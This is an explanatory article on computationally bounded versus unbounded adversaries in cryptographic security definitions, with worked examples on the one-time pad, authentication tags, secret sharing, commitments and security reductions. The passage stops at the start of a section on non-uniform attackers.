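# Computationally Bounded and Unbounded Adversaries in Security Definitions

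## What does a security definition say about the attacker?

Cryptography is the study of methods for keeping information secret, detecting tampering, and letting people who distrust one another compute things together. Cryptographers judge such a method against a security definition, which states mathematically what an attacker may see and do, and what counts as a break. The attacker, called the adversary, is an algorithm, and whoever writes the definition must decide how much computing it may do.

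Information-theoretic security, also called unconditional security, holds against an unbounded adversary, which has no limit on time or memory. Computational security holds only against a bounded adversary, and it nearly always rests on a hardness assumption, an unproved claim that no efficient algorithm solves some problem. A fast enough algorithm for that problem would invalidate the computational guarantee but would not affect an information-theoretic one.

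Both ideas are old. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon asked how well a cipher holds up when the enemy has "unlimited time and manpower". In 1955 the mathematician John Nash wrote to the US National Security Agency that a cipher the enemy could break in principle might still be good enough if the computation took long enough. His letters, quoted in Rosulek's *Basing Cryptography on Intractable Computations*, stayed classified until 2012. Most encryption in daily use now relies on Nash's principle.

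### The guessing game

Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a message of a million bits, roughly a novella in plain text, and Eve can read everything that passes between them. Alice and Bob share a secret key, and Eve knows everything else about the system, including the encryption method. This assumption goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works.

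A security definition should require more than that the attacker fail to recover the message, because a ciphertext (the encrypted text) can leak information without revealing the whole message. Boneh and Shoup (2016), in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, describe an attacker who knows that the message is either "ATTACK AT DAWN" or "ATTACK AT DUSK", with equal probability. Suppose 800 keys encrypt the dawn message to the ciphertext that the attacker intercepted, and only 600 keys encrypt the dusk message to it. The attacker still can't be certain which message was sent, but a guess of dawn is now right 800 times in 1,400, or about 57% of the time, instead of 50%.

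The standard definition, semantic security, catches leaks of this kind with a game. Shoup (2004), in *Sequences of Games*, traces it to work by Goldwasser and Micali in 1984. In its simplest form it runs as follows:

1. The adversary picks two messages of the same length, m0 and m1, and hands them to the challenger, an honest program that stands in for Alice.
2. The challenger draws a fresh random key, encrypts one of the two messages and returns the ciphertext.
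3. The adversary outputs 0 or 1, its guess at which message the challenger encrypted.

The score is the adversary's advantage:

advantage = | Pr[output 1, given an encryption of m0] − Pr[output 1, given an encryption of m1] |

An adversary that ignores the ciphertext and flips a coin scores 0, and one that always tells the two messages apart scores 1. Some texts, including Shoup's, instead measure how far the probability of a correct guess is from 1/2, which gives half the value. If the challenger picks the message by a fair coin flip, an adversary that guesses right 60% of the time has advantage 0.2 on the scale used here and 0.1 on Shoup's.

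The definition lets the adversary write both messages because, according to The Joy of Cryptography's *Unconditional Cryptography*, outsiders nearly always have some influence over what people encrypt, and a guarantee that held only for messages nobody had influenced would be of little use. It requires the two messages to be the same length because most ciphers reveal a message's length, a leak the definition deliberately allows. Boneh and Shoup warn that this leak can be fatal. If Alice is answering a yes-or-no question, the length of her ciphertext reveals the answer unless she pads "no" to three characters.

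### What the adversary sees, does and computes

In the game above, the adversary sees only one ciphertext under the key. In the chosen-plaintext game in Wu's *Cryptographic Definitions*, the adversary can submit many pairs of messages, and the challenger answers each pair with a ciphertext under the same key. In the chosen-ciphertext game, the adversary can also request the decryption of any ciphertext except those the challenger gave it.

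A security definition separately specifies how the adversary behaves, which matters most in protocols with several participants, some of whom the adversary controls. Suppose three hospitals want to compute their total number of patients with some disease without revealing their own counts to one another. A semi-honest hospital follows the protocol exactly but tries to learn more from the messages it received. A malicious hospital may do anything, including sending false values, telling its two partners different things, or stopping halfway. In *Security Models*, Villar (2025) calls these adversaries passive and active. He also distinguishes an adversary that chooses which participants to corrupt before the attack starts from one that chooses during the attack.

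The adversary's computing power is a third setting, independent of the other two. An unbounded adversary can be semi-honest, and a malicious one can have very little computing power. "Secure against an unbounded adversary" is therefore an incomplete claim unless we also know what that adversary sees and whether it may deviate from the protocol.

### A million-bit message and two pads

The one-time pad, which Gilbert Vernam patented in 1919, combines each bit of the message with the matching bit of the key using exclusive-or (XOR, written ⊕). XOR gives 0 if the two bits agree and 1 if they differ, so applying the same key again restores the message. To send the novella this way, Alice and Bob need a shared key, called the pad, made of a million fair coin flips.

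The Joy of Cryptography checks the security by hand for two-bit messages. If the message is 01, the keys 00, 01, 10 and 11 give the ciphertexts 01, 00, 11 and 10. Each ciphertext appears once, with probability 1/4. Any other message gives the same four ciphertexts with the same probabilities, so the ciphertext contains no information about which message Alice sent. The same argument works for a million bits. For any message m and ciphertext c, exactly one key, k = m ⊕ c, encrypts m to c, and Alice's coin flips produce that key with probability 2^−1,000,000 whatever the message is.

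If Eve tries all 2^1,000,000 pads, she obtains every million-bit text exactly once. Most are gibberish, but they also include the true message, the same message with different dates, and a denial of it. She has no way to tell which is right. If she thought dawn and dusk were equally likely before she saw the ciphertext, she still does afterwards, so her advantage is exactly 0 however long she computes.

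Sharing a million random bits in advance is inconvenient, and Shannon proved that a perfectly secret cipher must have at least as many possible keys as messages. Practitioners therefore expand a short key with a pseudorandom generator, an efficient, deterministic algorithm G that turns a short random seed into a long string that looks random. Alice and Bob share a 128-bit seed s, each compute the million-bit string G(s), and use it as the pad in the same XOR step.

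But G can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^1,000,000 strings of a million bits. An unbounded Eve can run G on every seed and XOR each result with the ciphertext, which leaves her with at most 2^128 candidate messages. If the novella is in ordinary ASCII, each of its 125,000 bytes begins with a 0. If G's outputs behave like random bits, the probability that a wrong seed gives a message with this property is about 2^−125,000, so in practice only the true message survives.

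Eve can win the game with the same search. She submits two random messages, m0 and m1, receives the ciphertext c, and looks for a seed s with G(s) = c ⊕ m0. If the challenger encrypted m0, such a seed exists. If the challenger encrypted m1, then c ⊕ m0 is a uniformly random string, which equals one of G's outputs with probability at most 2^128 / 2^1,000,000, or 2^−999,872. Eve's advantage is therefore at least 1 − 2^−999,872.

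Rosulek's prices for processor cycles, based on cloud rates in October 2018, give a rough idea of what the search would cost a real attacker. At those rates, 2^50 cycles cost $3.50, 2^75 cost $130 million, and 2^92 cost about $20 trillion, the annual output of the United States. He compares 2^128 to "a billion human civilizations' worth of effort". Testing a seed takes many cycles, which would raise the cost, but purpose-built hardware would lower it. The attack that broke the hash function SHA-1 in 2017 took about 2^63 evaluations of the function. Searching 2^128 seeds takes 2^65 (about 37 billion billion) times as many trials.

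That rules out brute force, but not a faster way to tell G's output from coin flips. Nobody has proved, for any generator in use, that no such shortcut exists.

### Measuring the leak

The advantage is the score of one adversary. To find the best score that any adversary could reach, cryptographers use statistical distance. Take two random quantities X and Y, add up the gaps between their probabilities over every possible value z, and halve the sum:

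Δ(X, Y) = ½ · Σ | Pr[X = z] − Pr[Y = z] |

The distance is 0 when X and Y have the same distribution and 1 when they have no possible value in common. It equals the largest difference between them that any yes-or-no test can detect, however much computation the test needs. If X is the ciphertext of m0 and Y the ciphertext of m1, then Δ is the best advantage an unbounded adversary can achieve with those two messages.

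If a one-bit pad comes from a biased coin that gives 1 with probability 0.6, then 0 encrypts to 1 with probability 0.6, and 1 encrypts to 1 with probability 0.4. The two messages' probabilities differ by 0.2 for each possible ciphertext, and half the sum of these differences gives a distance of 0.2. With the million-bit random pad, the distance is 0 for every pair of messages. With the stretched pad, an unbounded Eve can pick two messages that have no possible ciphertext in common, so their distance is exactly 1.

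There are also cases in between. Suppose Alice excludes the all-zeros pad because it would send her message in the clear. The Joy of Cryptography sets this precaution as an exercise. A ciphertext now never equals its own message, so Eve can rule out one candidate. For million-bit messages, the distance becomes 1/(2^1,000,000 − 1), which is not 0 but is too small to matter. For two-bit messages, it is 1/3.

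These cases correspond to the grades of security in common use:

| Grade | Adversaries covered | Limit on the advantage | The million-bit message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | All, including unbounded ones | Exactly 0 | Random pad |
| Statistical | All, including unbounded ones | A stated tiny number | Random pad with the all-zeros string ruled out |
| Computational | Only those within a computing budget | A tiny number | Pad stretched from a 128-bit seed, if G has no shortcut |

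Perfect and statistical security together make up information-theoretic security. According to Brown University's *CSCI 1510*, computational security relaxes perfect security in two ways, by tolerating a tiny leak and by limiting the adversary's computing. The stretched pad needs the limit on computing because the seed search would otherwise succeed. It also needs the tolerance for a tiny leak, because an adversary that tests one random seed finds the right one with probability 2^−128, which would otherwise count as a break.

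### How much computing, and how small a leak?

A definition can set the limits with specific numbers. Boneh and Shoup, for example, would consider a scheme secure for all practical purposes if 10,000 computers working for ten years gained an advantage of at most 2^−100. Such a bound is easy to understand, but it becomes outdated as hardware improves.

Theorists usually let the key grow instead. The security parameter, written λ, sets how hard the scheme should be to break; for the stretched pad it is the seed length, 128. An adversary runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of λ, up to a constant factor. If that power is λ^3, for example, it comes to about 2.1 million steps at λ = 128. Doubling the seed to 256 bits multiplies this number by eight, but raises the number of trials in the seed search from 2^128 to 2^256.

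A function of λ is negligible if it eventually drops below 1/λ^c for every fixed c. The chance of guessing a seed in one try, 2^−λ, is negligible, and at λ = 128 it is about 3 × 10^−39. Rosulek puts the chance of winning the Powerball lottery jackpot at about 2^−28 and of getting royal flushes in two consecutive poker games at 2^−40. The function 1/λ^5 is not negligible, although at λ = 128 it is only one in 34 billion. An adversary that repeats an attack with this success probability λ^5 times still runs in polynomial time and can expect to succeed.

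The asymptotic approach has two drawbacks. An algorithm that takes λ^1000 steps counts as efficient, even though nobody could run it. More seriously, "polynomial" and "negligible" describe what happens as λ grows, but Alice's seed has a fixed length. Asymptotic security means that a longer seed will eventually put attackers further behind, but she needs concrete numbers to judge whether 128 bits are enough today.

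### What "unbounded" and "unconditional" leave out

An unbounded adversary has unlimited time to compute, but her information is still limited. With the random pad, Eve sees one ciphertext and none of the key. If she bribed someone for half the pad, she could read half the message. That wouldn't contradict the theorem, which assumes she has learned nothing about the pad.

An "unconditional" security proof uses no hardness assumption, but it still depends on other conditions. The Joy of Cryptography lists several for the one-time pad, including that the key is uniformly random, that the adversary learns nothing about the key and cannot make Alice use it twice, that nobody alters the ciphertext in transit, and that nobody measures how long the encryption takes or how much power it draws. If any of these conditions fails, the proof no longer applies.

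An attacker may need very little computation when a pad is reused. If Alice encrypts two messages with the same pad, Eve can XOR the ciphertexts, which cancels the pad and leaves the XOR of the two messages. In one of the book's exercises, the reader is given two five-letter ciphertexts under a single key and must decide whether the words are "alpha" and "bravo" or "delta" and "gamma". The reader can work this out with pencil and paper from the second letters.

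Tampering takes even less work. If Eve flips bit 500,000 of the ciphertext, the same bit of Bob's decrypted message flips too. If she knows that the message states a sum of money at that point, and knows the sum, she can change it to a different one. The secrecy proof still holds because she has learned nothing from the ciphertext. To detect the change, Bob needs a separate safeguard with its own security definition.

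## What can be guaranteed against an attacker with unlimited computing power?

Against an unbounded adversary, Alice and Bob can keep messages secret, detect tampering and split a secret among several people, provided they start with secrets that the adversary lacks. If they start with none, the adversary can reconstruct what they know by search. That rules out public-key encryption, signatures that anyone can check, and agreeing on a key in public.

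### Shannon's theorem

Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* proves that a perfectly secret cipher must have at least as many possible keys as messages. No such cipher can therefore use a shorter key than the one-time pad does. Brown University's course notes give a short modern proof.

Suppose a cipher has fewer keys than possible messages, and Eve intercepts a ciphertext c from Alice. Eve decrypts c under every key and lists the results. Each key yields one message, so at least one possible message m′ is missing from the list. Alice cannot have sent m′, because decrypting c under her key would then have given m′. Eve can now rule out a message she previously thought possible, so the cipher is not perfectly secret.

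If Alice has three possible orders (attack, retreat, hold) but only two keys, Eve can always rule out at least one order by trying both keys on the ciphertext. If the pad for a million-bit novella is one bit too short, trying every possible pad gives Eve at most half of all million-bit texts, and she can rule out the rest.

Under the theorem, the key length Alice needs depends on how many messages are possible, not on how long they are. If she only ever sends one of 1,000 standard orders, she can number them and encrypt the number with a ten-bit pad, however long the orders are. Maurer (1999), in *Information-Theoretic Cryptography*, states the bound in terms of entropy, a measure of average uncertainty in bits. The key must have at least as much entropy as the message. The theorem also implies that a key can't be reused, because encrypting two messages of a million bits each under one key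 amounts to encrypting a single message of two million bits, which needs a key of two million bits.

### A small leak saves almost nothing

Perfect secrecy allows no leakage at all. Dodis proved in *Shannon Impossibility, Revisited* (2012) that tolerating a tiny leak does not allow a much shorter key. In his attack, written here in terms of the guessing game, Eve draws m0 and m1 at random from all possible messages, submits them and receives the ciphertext c. She decrypts c under every key and checks whether any key gives m0.

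If the challenger encrypted m0, it certainly turns up. If the challenger encrypted m1, then c has nothing to do with m0. Eve's list holds at most |K| of the |M| possible messages, where |K| is the number of keys and |M| the number of messages, so m0 is on it with probability at most |K|/|M|. Therefore

advantage ≥ 1 − |K| / |M|

To keep Eve's advantage at most ε, Alice needs at least (1 − ε)·|M| keys, so she can shorten the key by at most log2(1/(1 − ε)) bits. Even allowing an advantage of 1/2, which would make the cipher very weak, saves at most one bit. A pad ten bits too short gives Eve an advantage of at least 0.999. The bound is nearly tight, since Dodis notes that removing a fraction ε/2 of the keys from a one-time pad gives Eve an advantage of at most ε.

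Limiting Eve's computing power is not enough if we still insist on zero leakage. As with the stretched pad, she can test one random key. It decrypts c to m0 with probability at least 1/|K| if the challenger encrypted m0 and 1/|M| if not, so she has some advantage whenever there are fewer keys than messages. A cipher with a short key can therefore be secure only if we both limit Eve's computing power and allow some leakage. Dodis calls this folklore, and wrote the note because he could not find a clean proof of it.

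Using quantum states does not avoid Shannon's bound either. In *Quantum encryption and generalized Shannon impossibility*, Lai and Chung (2019) proved a version of the bound for quantum encryption that allows for imperfect secrecy and occasional decryption errors.

A weaker goal does permit shorter keys. In 2002 Russell and Wang considered messages that Eve already finds hard to guess, and required only that the ciphertext not help her predict the answer to any yes-or-no question about the message. Suppose that, given what Eve knows, no n-bit message has probability above 2^−(n−ℓ). A key of ℓ + s bits then limits her advantage to an amount that shrinks exponentially in s. For a completely random message, ℓ is 0 and a short key is enough. But if Eve has already narrowed the message down to "ATTACK AT DAWN" or "ATTACK AT DUSK", ℓ is n − 1 and the key is as long as the message again. The standard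 definition covers this case too, since Alice rarely knows what Eve knows.

### Authentication with a short key

Bob also needs to know that nobody altered the message on the way. Alice can attach a tag, a short number that she computes from the message and a secret key. The simplest version uses a prime p and two random numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1, which Alice and Bob share in advance. For a message m, also a number below p,

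tag = a·m + b mod p

where "mod p" means the remainder after division by p. Bob computes the tag himself and rejects the message if the two differ. The method goes back to Carter and Wegman (1981), in *New hash functions and their use in authentication and set equality*. In their approach, a secretly chosen function condenses the message and a one-time key masks the result. Here a·m is the condensed message and b is the mask.

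Suppose p = 101, a = 37 and b = 58, and the message is 20, an order to pay 20 dollars. The sum 37·20 + 58 is 798, which leaves remainder 91 when divided by 101, so Alice sends (20, 91). Eve intercepts it and wants Bob to pay 70. She knows that 20a + b leaves remainder 91, and 101 pairs (a, b) satisfy this, one for each value of a. The tag for 70 is 91 + 50a mod 101. Because 101 is prime, 50a takes every remainder exactly once as a runs from 0 to 100, so each pair gives a different tag for 70, and all 101 tags are equally likely. The correct tag is 22, but Eve's best guess succeeds with probability 1/101, or about 1%.

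Unlimited computing power doesn't improve these odds, because Eve can test a guess only by sending it to Bob. Each rejection rules out one value of a, so if Bob allowed 101 attempts, she would certainly succeed. He has to limit failed attempts or use a much larger prime. With p = 2^127 − 1, a single guess succeeds with probability about 6 × 10^−39.

For a long text, Alice can cut the message into blocks m1, ..., mL, each a number below p, and compute

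tag = m1·a + m2·a² + ... + mL·a^L + b mod p

If Eve substitutes a different text of the same length, her forged tag is correct only if the secret value *a* solves a particular polynomial equation of degree at most L. That equation has at most L solutions modulo the prime p, so she succeeds with probability at most L/p. The novella divides into L = 7,937 blocks of 126 bits, so with p = 2^127 − 1 the probability is below 2^−114. The key for the tag is 254 bits long, whereas keeping the same text secret requires a key of a million bits.

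Dodis, Fuller and Golovnev (2013), in *Optimality of One-time MACs and Shannon Impossibility*, give general bounds on key length. A key of 2·log2(n/δ) bits is enough to limit the probability of forging an n-bit message to δ. At least 2·log2(1/δ) bits are necessary, even if the only possible messages are "yes" and "no". For a million-bit message and δ = 2^−100, the shortest sufficient key is therefore between 200 and 240 bits.

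Their lower bound comes from a counting argument. Suppose there are N equally likely keys. If "yes" has at most √N possible tags, Eve guesses the most common one and is right with probability at least 1/√N before she has seen anything. If it has more, seeing the tag of "yes" narrows down the key. She picks at random one of the keys that still fit and uses it to compute the tag of "no", which succeeds with probability at least 1/√N on average. The example with p = 101 has 101² keys, so its forgery probability of 1/101 is the lowest possible. Maurer describes half of the key as protecting against an invented message and the other half as protecting against a replaced one.

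If Alice tags a second message under the same key, Eve can recover the key. Suppose Alice also sends an order for 21 dollars, with tag 27. Eve subtracts the two tags and gets 27 − 91 = −64, which is 37 mod 101. This difference equals a because the orders differ by one dollar, and Eve can then compute b from either tag. Alice can safely keep a if she uses a new b for each message, so n messages need n + 1 secret numbers in all. No scheme can achieve the same forgery probability with less key material, by Maurer's bound for repeated use.

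### Splitting a secret

Keeping only one copy of a key risks losing it, but every extra copy is another that could be stolen. In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir (1979) showed how to divide a secret into n shares so that any k of them recover it, while any k − 1 reveal no information about it.

Shamir started from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock up their documents so that any six can open the cabinet but no five can. Each group of five requires a separate lock that none of its members can open but every other scientist can. There are 462 groups of five, so the cabinet needs 462 locks. Each scientist must carry 252 keys, whereas in Shamir's scheme each carries one number.

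The scheme rests on the fact that two points determine a straight line and one point does not. For a two-of-three scheme, a dealer who knows the secret D picks a random slope s and hands out points on the line

q(x) = D + s·x mod p

Let p = 101, D = 42 and s = 73. The shares are q(1) = 14, q(2) = 87 and q(3) = 59. If the first two holders combine their shares, they can compute the slope, 87 − 14 = 73, and subtract it from q(1) to get q(0) = 14 − 73 = −59, which is 42 mod 101.

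The first holder alone knows only that D + s leaves remainder 14. Each of the 101 possible secrets matches exactly one slope. For example, the slope would be 14 if D were 0 and 13 if D were 1. Because the dealer chose the slope uniformly, all 101 secrets remain as likely as before. The same holds for the other two holders because 2 and 3 have inverses modulo 101. It would fail in ordinary whole numbers because D + 2s is odd exactly when D is odd, so the second holder would learn whether the secret was odd.

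For a larger threshold k, the dealer uses a polynomial of degree k − 1 with random coefficients and D as its constant term. Exactly one such polynomial fits any k − 1 shares and any candidate secret, so the same argument applies. Shamir also pointed out that the dealer can issue a share to a new employee without changing the existing ones, or replace all the shares by choosing a new polynomial with the same constant term, which makes previously stolen shares useless. The dealer can also give a company president three shares and an ordinary executive one.

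Each share is as long as the secret, which is the shortest it can be. After k − 1 holders pool their shares, every secret is still possible, and one more share must determine which is correct. That share therefore needs at least as many possible values as the secret. This is Shannon's counting argument again, and the one-time pad is itself a two-of-two scheme whose shares are the key and the ciphertext.

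Shamir's proof covers only secrecy. If the second holder reports 88 instead of 87, the first two holders reconstruct 41 instead of 42, and no one can detect the lie from the two numbers alone. Protocols that compute on shared secrets have to handle holders who lie about their shares.

### Agreeing on a key in public

Authentication and secret sharing both begin with someone handing out secrets. Suppose Alice and Bob start with no shared secret. They can toss private coins and exchange as many messages as they like, while Eve reads every message without altering any. Alice and Bob then each compute a key from the messages and their own coin tosses.

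Eve can always find this key. She lists every sequence of coin tosses that would have made Alice send the recorded messages, given Bob's replies. She then picks one at random and computes the key that Alice would have derived from it.

If the protocol always works, Eve's key is the same as Bob's even when her sequence differs from the one Alice tossed. If Alice had tossed Eve's sequence instead, Bob would have received the same messages, sent the same replies and ended up with the same key. Alice would have agreed with him, so the key Eve computed from that sequence is Bob's. If the protocol sometimes fails, Eve matches Bob's key exactly as often as Alice does. This is because, once the conversation is fixed, Eve's sequence has the same distribution as Alice's and is also independent of Bob's coins.

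Diffie and Hellman (1976) proposed a protocol for this purpose in *New Directions in Cryptography*, and an example with small numbers shows how the search works. Everyone knows the prime 23 and the base 5. Alice picks the secret exponent 6 and announces 5^6 = 8 mod 23. Bob picks 15 and announces 5^15 = 19 mod 23. Alice computes 19^6 and Bob computes 8^15, and both get 2. Eve multiplies fives together until she reaches 8, which takes six factors, and then computes 19^6 herself. For a 200-bit prime, Diffie and Hellman estimated that the honest users need at most 400 multiplications each, while the eavesdropper needs about 10^30 operations by the best method they knew, which an unbounded Eve could still carry out.

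The argument assumes that the conversation is the only link between Alice's information and Bob's. It does not apply if they start with correlated data that Eve knows imperfectly, as when all three receive the same faint satellite signal with different errors. Maurer's bound limits the key's length according to how much Alice's and Bob's data have in common.

### Public-key encryption

In public-key encryption, Bob runs a key-generation algorithm on random coin tosses, publishes the encryption key and keeps the private decryption key. With unlimited computing power, Eve can run the same algorithm on every possible sequence of tosses until it outputs Bob's public key along with a private key. This private key may differ from Bob's, but it still decrypts his messages. Bob could have generated it himself, and Alice would have encrypted in the same way because the public key is the same, so decryption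 would have had to work.

If Eve has only a few candidate messages, she doesn't need to find the private key. She can encrypt "ATTACK AT DAWN" and "ATTACK AT DUSK" under the public key with every possible choice of the encryption's random coins, and see which message produces the ciphertext she intercepted.

Diffie and Hellman stated this limit in the paper that proposed public-key systems. The public information determines the secret, so Eve can find it by search if she has unlimited computing power. Search is useless against a one-time pad because she cannot tell which candidate key is right. Diffie and Hellman illustrated this ambiguity with the three-letter cryptogram XMD, in which each letter stands for another. It could mean "now", "and" or "the", and Eve cannot determine which from those three letters, however much she computes. A public key removes the ambiguity because she can check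 every candidate against it.

### Signatures that anyone can check

An authentication tag convinces Bob that Alice sent a message, but it would not convince a judge, because Bob also knows the key and could have computed the tag himself. Diffie and Hellman give the example of a dishonest stockbroker who forges a client's orders to cover up unauthorised trades. The client could also disown a real order that lost money. A digital signature is meant to settle such disputes, because only the signer can produce it and anyone can check it with a public procedure.

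An unbounded forger can succeed because the public checking procedure lets her test signatures herself. She chooses any message and runs the procedure on every string up to the maximum signature length until it accepts one. An acceptable signature must exist because the signer is able to sign that message. With a shared-key tag, she could test guesses only by sending them to Bob.

In *Security Notions for Unconditionally Secure Signature Schemes* (2002), Shikata, Hanaoka and colleagues worked out how signature schemes must change to stay secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power. They were concerned with court records, leases and other documents that must stay trustworthy for 50 years or more. They state as a theorem that every verifier needs a verification key kept secret from all the other verifiers. If the scheme tolerates a small probability of accepting a bad signature,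 the key must be secret from the signer as well.

A crude scheme shows why keys are hidden from the signer. Suppose Alice shares a separate tag key with each of ten verifiers and signs a contract by attaching ten tags, one for each verifier. No verifier can forge a tag that another will accept, except by a lucky guess. But Alice knows all ten keys, so she can attach a correct tag for Bob and a wrong one for the arbiter. Bob accepts the contract, but when Alice later denies signing it, the arbiter finds that the tag fails the check, which supports her denial.

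Secret verification keys bring other limits. In the model of Shikata and colleagues, a trusted authority generates all the keys and delivers them securely to a fixed list of participants. The model caps the number of participants who may collude, the number of signatures the signer may issue, and the number of signatures each verifier may check. The cap on checking has the same purpose as Bob's limit on failed tags, since every "accept" or "reject" gives a forger information about the verifier's key. Swanson and Stinson (2011) point out in *Unconditionally Secure Signature Schemes Revisited* that, because every user checks signatures differently, a verifier may accept a string that the signer did not produce. A security definition therefore has to specify whether a valid signature is one that a verifier accepts or one that the signer produced.

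### Commitments: one side must be bounded

A commitment works like a sealed envelope. Alice commits to a bit, 0 or 1, by sending Bob a string c that she computes from the bit and some random coins. Later she opens the commitment by revealing the bit and the coins, and Bob checks that they produce c. The commitment is hiding if Bob can learn nothing about the bit from c, and binding if Alice cannot open c as both 0 and 1. Sealed-bid auctions need both properties so that the auctioneer cannot read a bid before it is opened and the bidder cannot change it after submitting it.

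No commitment can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding. If c is perfectly hiding, it is equally likely to come from a 0 or a 1, so some choice of coins must produce the same c from the other bit. An unbounded Alice can search for those coins and then open c as either bit. If c is perfectly binding, only one bit can produce it, so an unbounded Bob can find that bit by trying both with all possible coins.

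In a toy commitment scheme modulo 23, Alice commits to the bit m by choosing a random r from 0 to 10 and sending 2^m · 3^r mod 23. Both bits give the same eleven possible values with equal probability, so the scheme hides the bit perfectly. Suppose Alice commits to 0 with r = 4 and sends 12. To open it as a 1, she needs 2·3^r mod 23 to equal 12, so she tries successive powers of 3 until she gets 6, at r = 8. Real schemes of this type use numbers so large that nobody knows how to finish the search in a practical amount of time.

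Relaxing both requirements slightly does not help. Let Δ be the statistical distance between commitments to 0 and commitments to 1, which is Bob's best advantage at guessing the bit. If Alice commits honestly to 0, the probability that her commitment c could not also have come from a 1 is at most Δ, because Bob could use that event to tell the two apart. An unbounded Alice can therefore open her commitment both ways with probability at least 1 − Δ. If Bob's advantage is at most 1%, she can cheat at least 99% of the time. A designer has to choose which party to protect unconditionally, and protect the other with a computational assumption or outside help, such as a trusted third person who holds the envelope.

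### What the guarantees cost

The schemes that do work all consume secret material that someone delivered in advance:

| Task | Secrets delivered beforehand | What one use consumes |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the million-bit novella | A million bits, shared by Alice and Bob | All of them |
| Authenticating it, forgery probability below 2^−114 | 254 bits, shared by Alice and Bob | 127 bits, if they keep a and replace b |
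| Sharing a secret two-of-three | One share per holder, each as long as the secret | The whole sharing, once two holders reveal their shares |
| Signing for a fixed list of verifiers | A different key for every participant, from a trusted authority | One of a fixed number of signatures |

Key length was the obvious obstacle in the 1970s, when Diffie and Hellman dismissed the one-time pad as too expensive for most uses. It matters much less now that a one-terabyte drive can hold pads for eight million novellas. Two diplomats who meet once could exchange enough key for a lifetime of letters.

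Delivering pads has not become cheap in the same way. Diffie and Hellman counted (n² − n)/2 pairs among n users who all want to talk privately, which is 499,500 for a thousand users and about 500 billion for a million. Each pair needs its own pad, which somebody must deliver secretly before the first message. Two businesses with no previous contact would have to wait for a courier before they could start negotiating. With public-key cryptography, each user publishes one key, which need not be kept secret in transit, but nobody must be able to replace it with another.

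A central authority could generate and deliver all the pads so that users wouldn't have to meet in pairs, but it could then read all their messages. In the signature model of Shikata and colleagues, the authority may erase the keys after distributing them, but users have to trust that it did. If it keeps a copy, it can sign in anyone's name without having to solve a hard computational problem.

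## What does computational security assume, and could the assumption be proved?

In 1976 Diffie and Hellman proposed defending only against eavesdroppers with limited computing power. Like Nash in his letters, which were still classified, they relied on making a break require too much computation. For this they needed one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert.

Their paper did not define exactly what a bounded attacker must fail to do. Goldwasser and Micali did so in *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984) with semantic security, the definition behind the guessing game. In earlier public-key schemes, the same message always gave the same ciphertext, so Eve could test a guess by encrypting it once. Goldwasser and Micali made encryption random and proved that anyone who could efficiently learn something about the message could also efficiently recognise squares modulo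 a product of two secret primes, which nobody knew how to do.

Andrew Yao's *Theory and Applications of Trapdoor Functions* (1982) had taken a similar step for randomness. It counted a string as random enough if no polynomial-time test could tell it from coin flips. Statistical distance sets no limit on a test's running time, so the stretched pad gets the worst possible score. Under Yao's definition, the stretched pad can be secure if the output of its generator G passes every polynomial-time test.

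### Turning an attacker into a distinguisher

The proof is a reduction, a recipe for converting any successful attack on the pad into a successful attack on G. Suppose Eve has a program that wins the guessing game against the stretched pad with advantage ε. We use it to build a distinguisher D, a program that receives a million-bit string w and must decide whether w came from G or from coin flips:

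1. D starts Eve's program and receives her two messages, m0 and m1.
2. D flips a coin to choose one of them, XORs it with w and hands over the result as the ciphertext.
3. If Eve's program guesses which message D chose, D outputs 1, meaning "from G". Otherwise D outputs 0.

If w came from G, the ciphertext is produced exactly as in the real scheme, so Eve's program guesses right with probability 1/2 + ε/2. If w consists of coin flips, the ciphertext is a one-time pad encryption, and any program guesses right with probability exactly 1/2. The probability that D outputs 1 is therefore ε/2 higher in the first case.

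D runs Eve's program once, however that program works, and adds only a coin flip and a million XORs. So if no fast program can tell G's output from coin flips, no fast program can break the pad. Cryptographers can then study G without considering every pair of messages Eve might choose, but the reduction is not evidence that G's output is hard to tell from coin flips.

### How much a reduction loses

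In concrete security, a scheme is (t, ε)-secure if every attacker that runs for at most t steps has advantage at most ε. Perfect secrecy is the extreme case, (∞, 0). Suppose a generator with a 256-bit seed is (2^80, 2^−60)-secure. D's extra work is about 2^20 steps, which is tiny compared with 2^80, so the pad is effectively (2^80, 2^−59)-secure. Cryptographers call a reduction tight when it weakens the bounds this little.

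Now suppose Alice sends 2^40 messages, about a trillion, each with a fresh seed. Eve submits a trillion pairs, and the challenger encrypts either the first message of every pair or the second. D has only one string w to test, so it puts w at a random position in the sequence. It uses real coin flips for the messages before that position and fresh outputs of G for those after it. Moving the position from the start of the sequence to the end changes Eve's success from 1/2 + ε/2 to 1/2 over 2^40 steps. D tests one of those steps at random, so its advantage is the average change per step, ε/2^41. The proof now limits Eve's advantage to 2^−19, or about one in 500,000, although the assumption about G has not changed.

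Other reductions lose time because they have to run an attacker repeatedly when its advantage is small, just as it takes roughly 1/ε² tosses to notice that a coin is biased by ε. Suppose the best algorithm for some problem takes 2^128 steps, and a reduction converts an attacker with running time t and advantage ε into an algorithm for the problem that takes t/ε² steps. For ε = 2^−20, the proof rules out attackers that run for fewer than 2^88 steps. For ε = 2^−40, it rules out only those that run for fewer than 2^48 steps, which a single three-gigahertz processor core completes in about 26 hours at one step per cycle. To rule out attackers that run for fewer than 2^88 steps with advantage 2^−40, the designer needs a problem that takes 2^168 steps, and therefore longer keys.

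A scheme with a loose reduction may be much stronger than its proof shows, since a loose reduction doesn't imply that a matching attack exists. But anyone who picks key lengths as if the reduction were tight is assuming security that the proof doesn't establish. Asymptotic security statements don't show how loose a reduction is, because they omit factors that count as polynomial, such as 2^40 messages or 1/ε² runs.

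### Attackers with built-in advice

A uniform attacker is a single program that works for every key length. A non-uniform attacker may be a different program for each length, with any useful data already built in, and the definition does not count the effort of finding that data.

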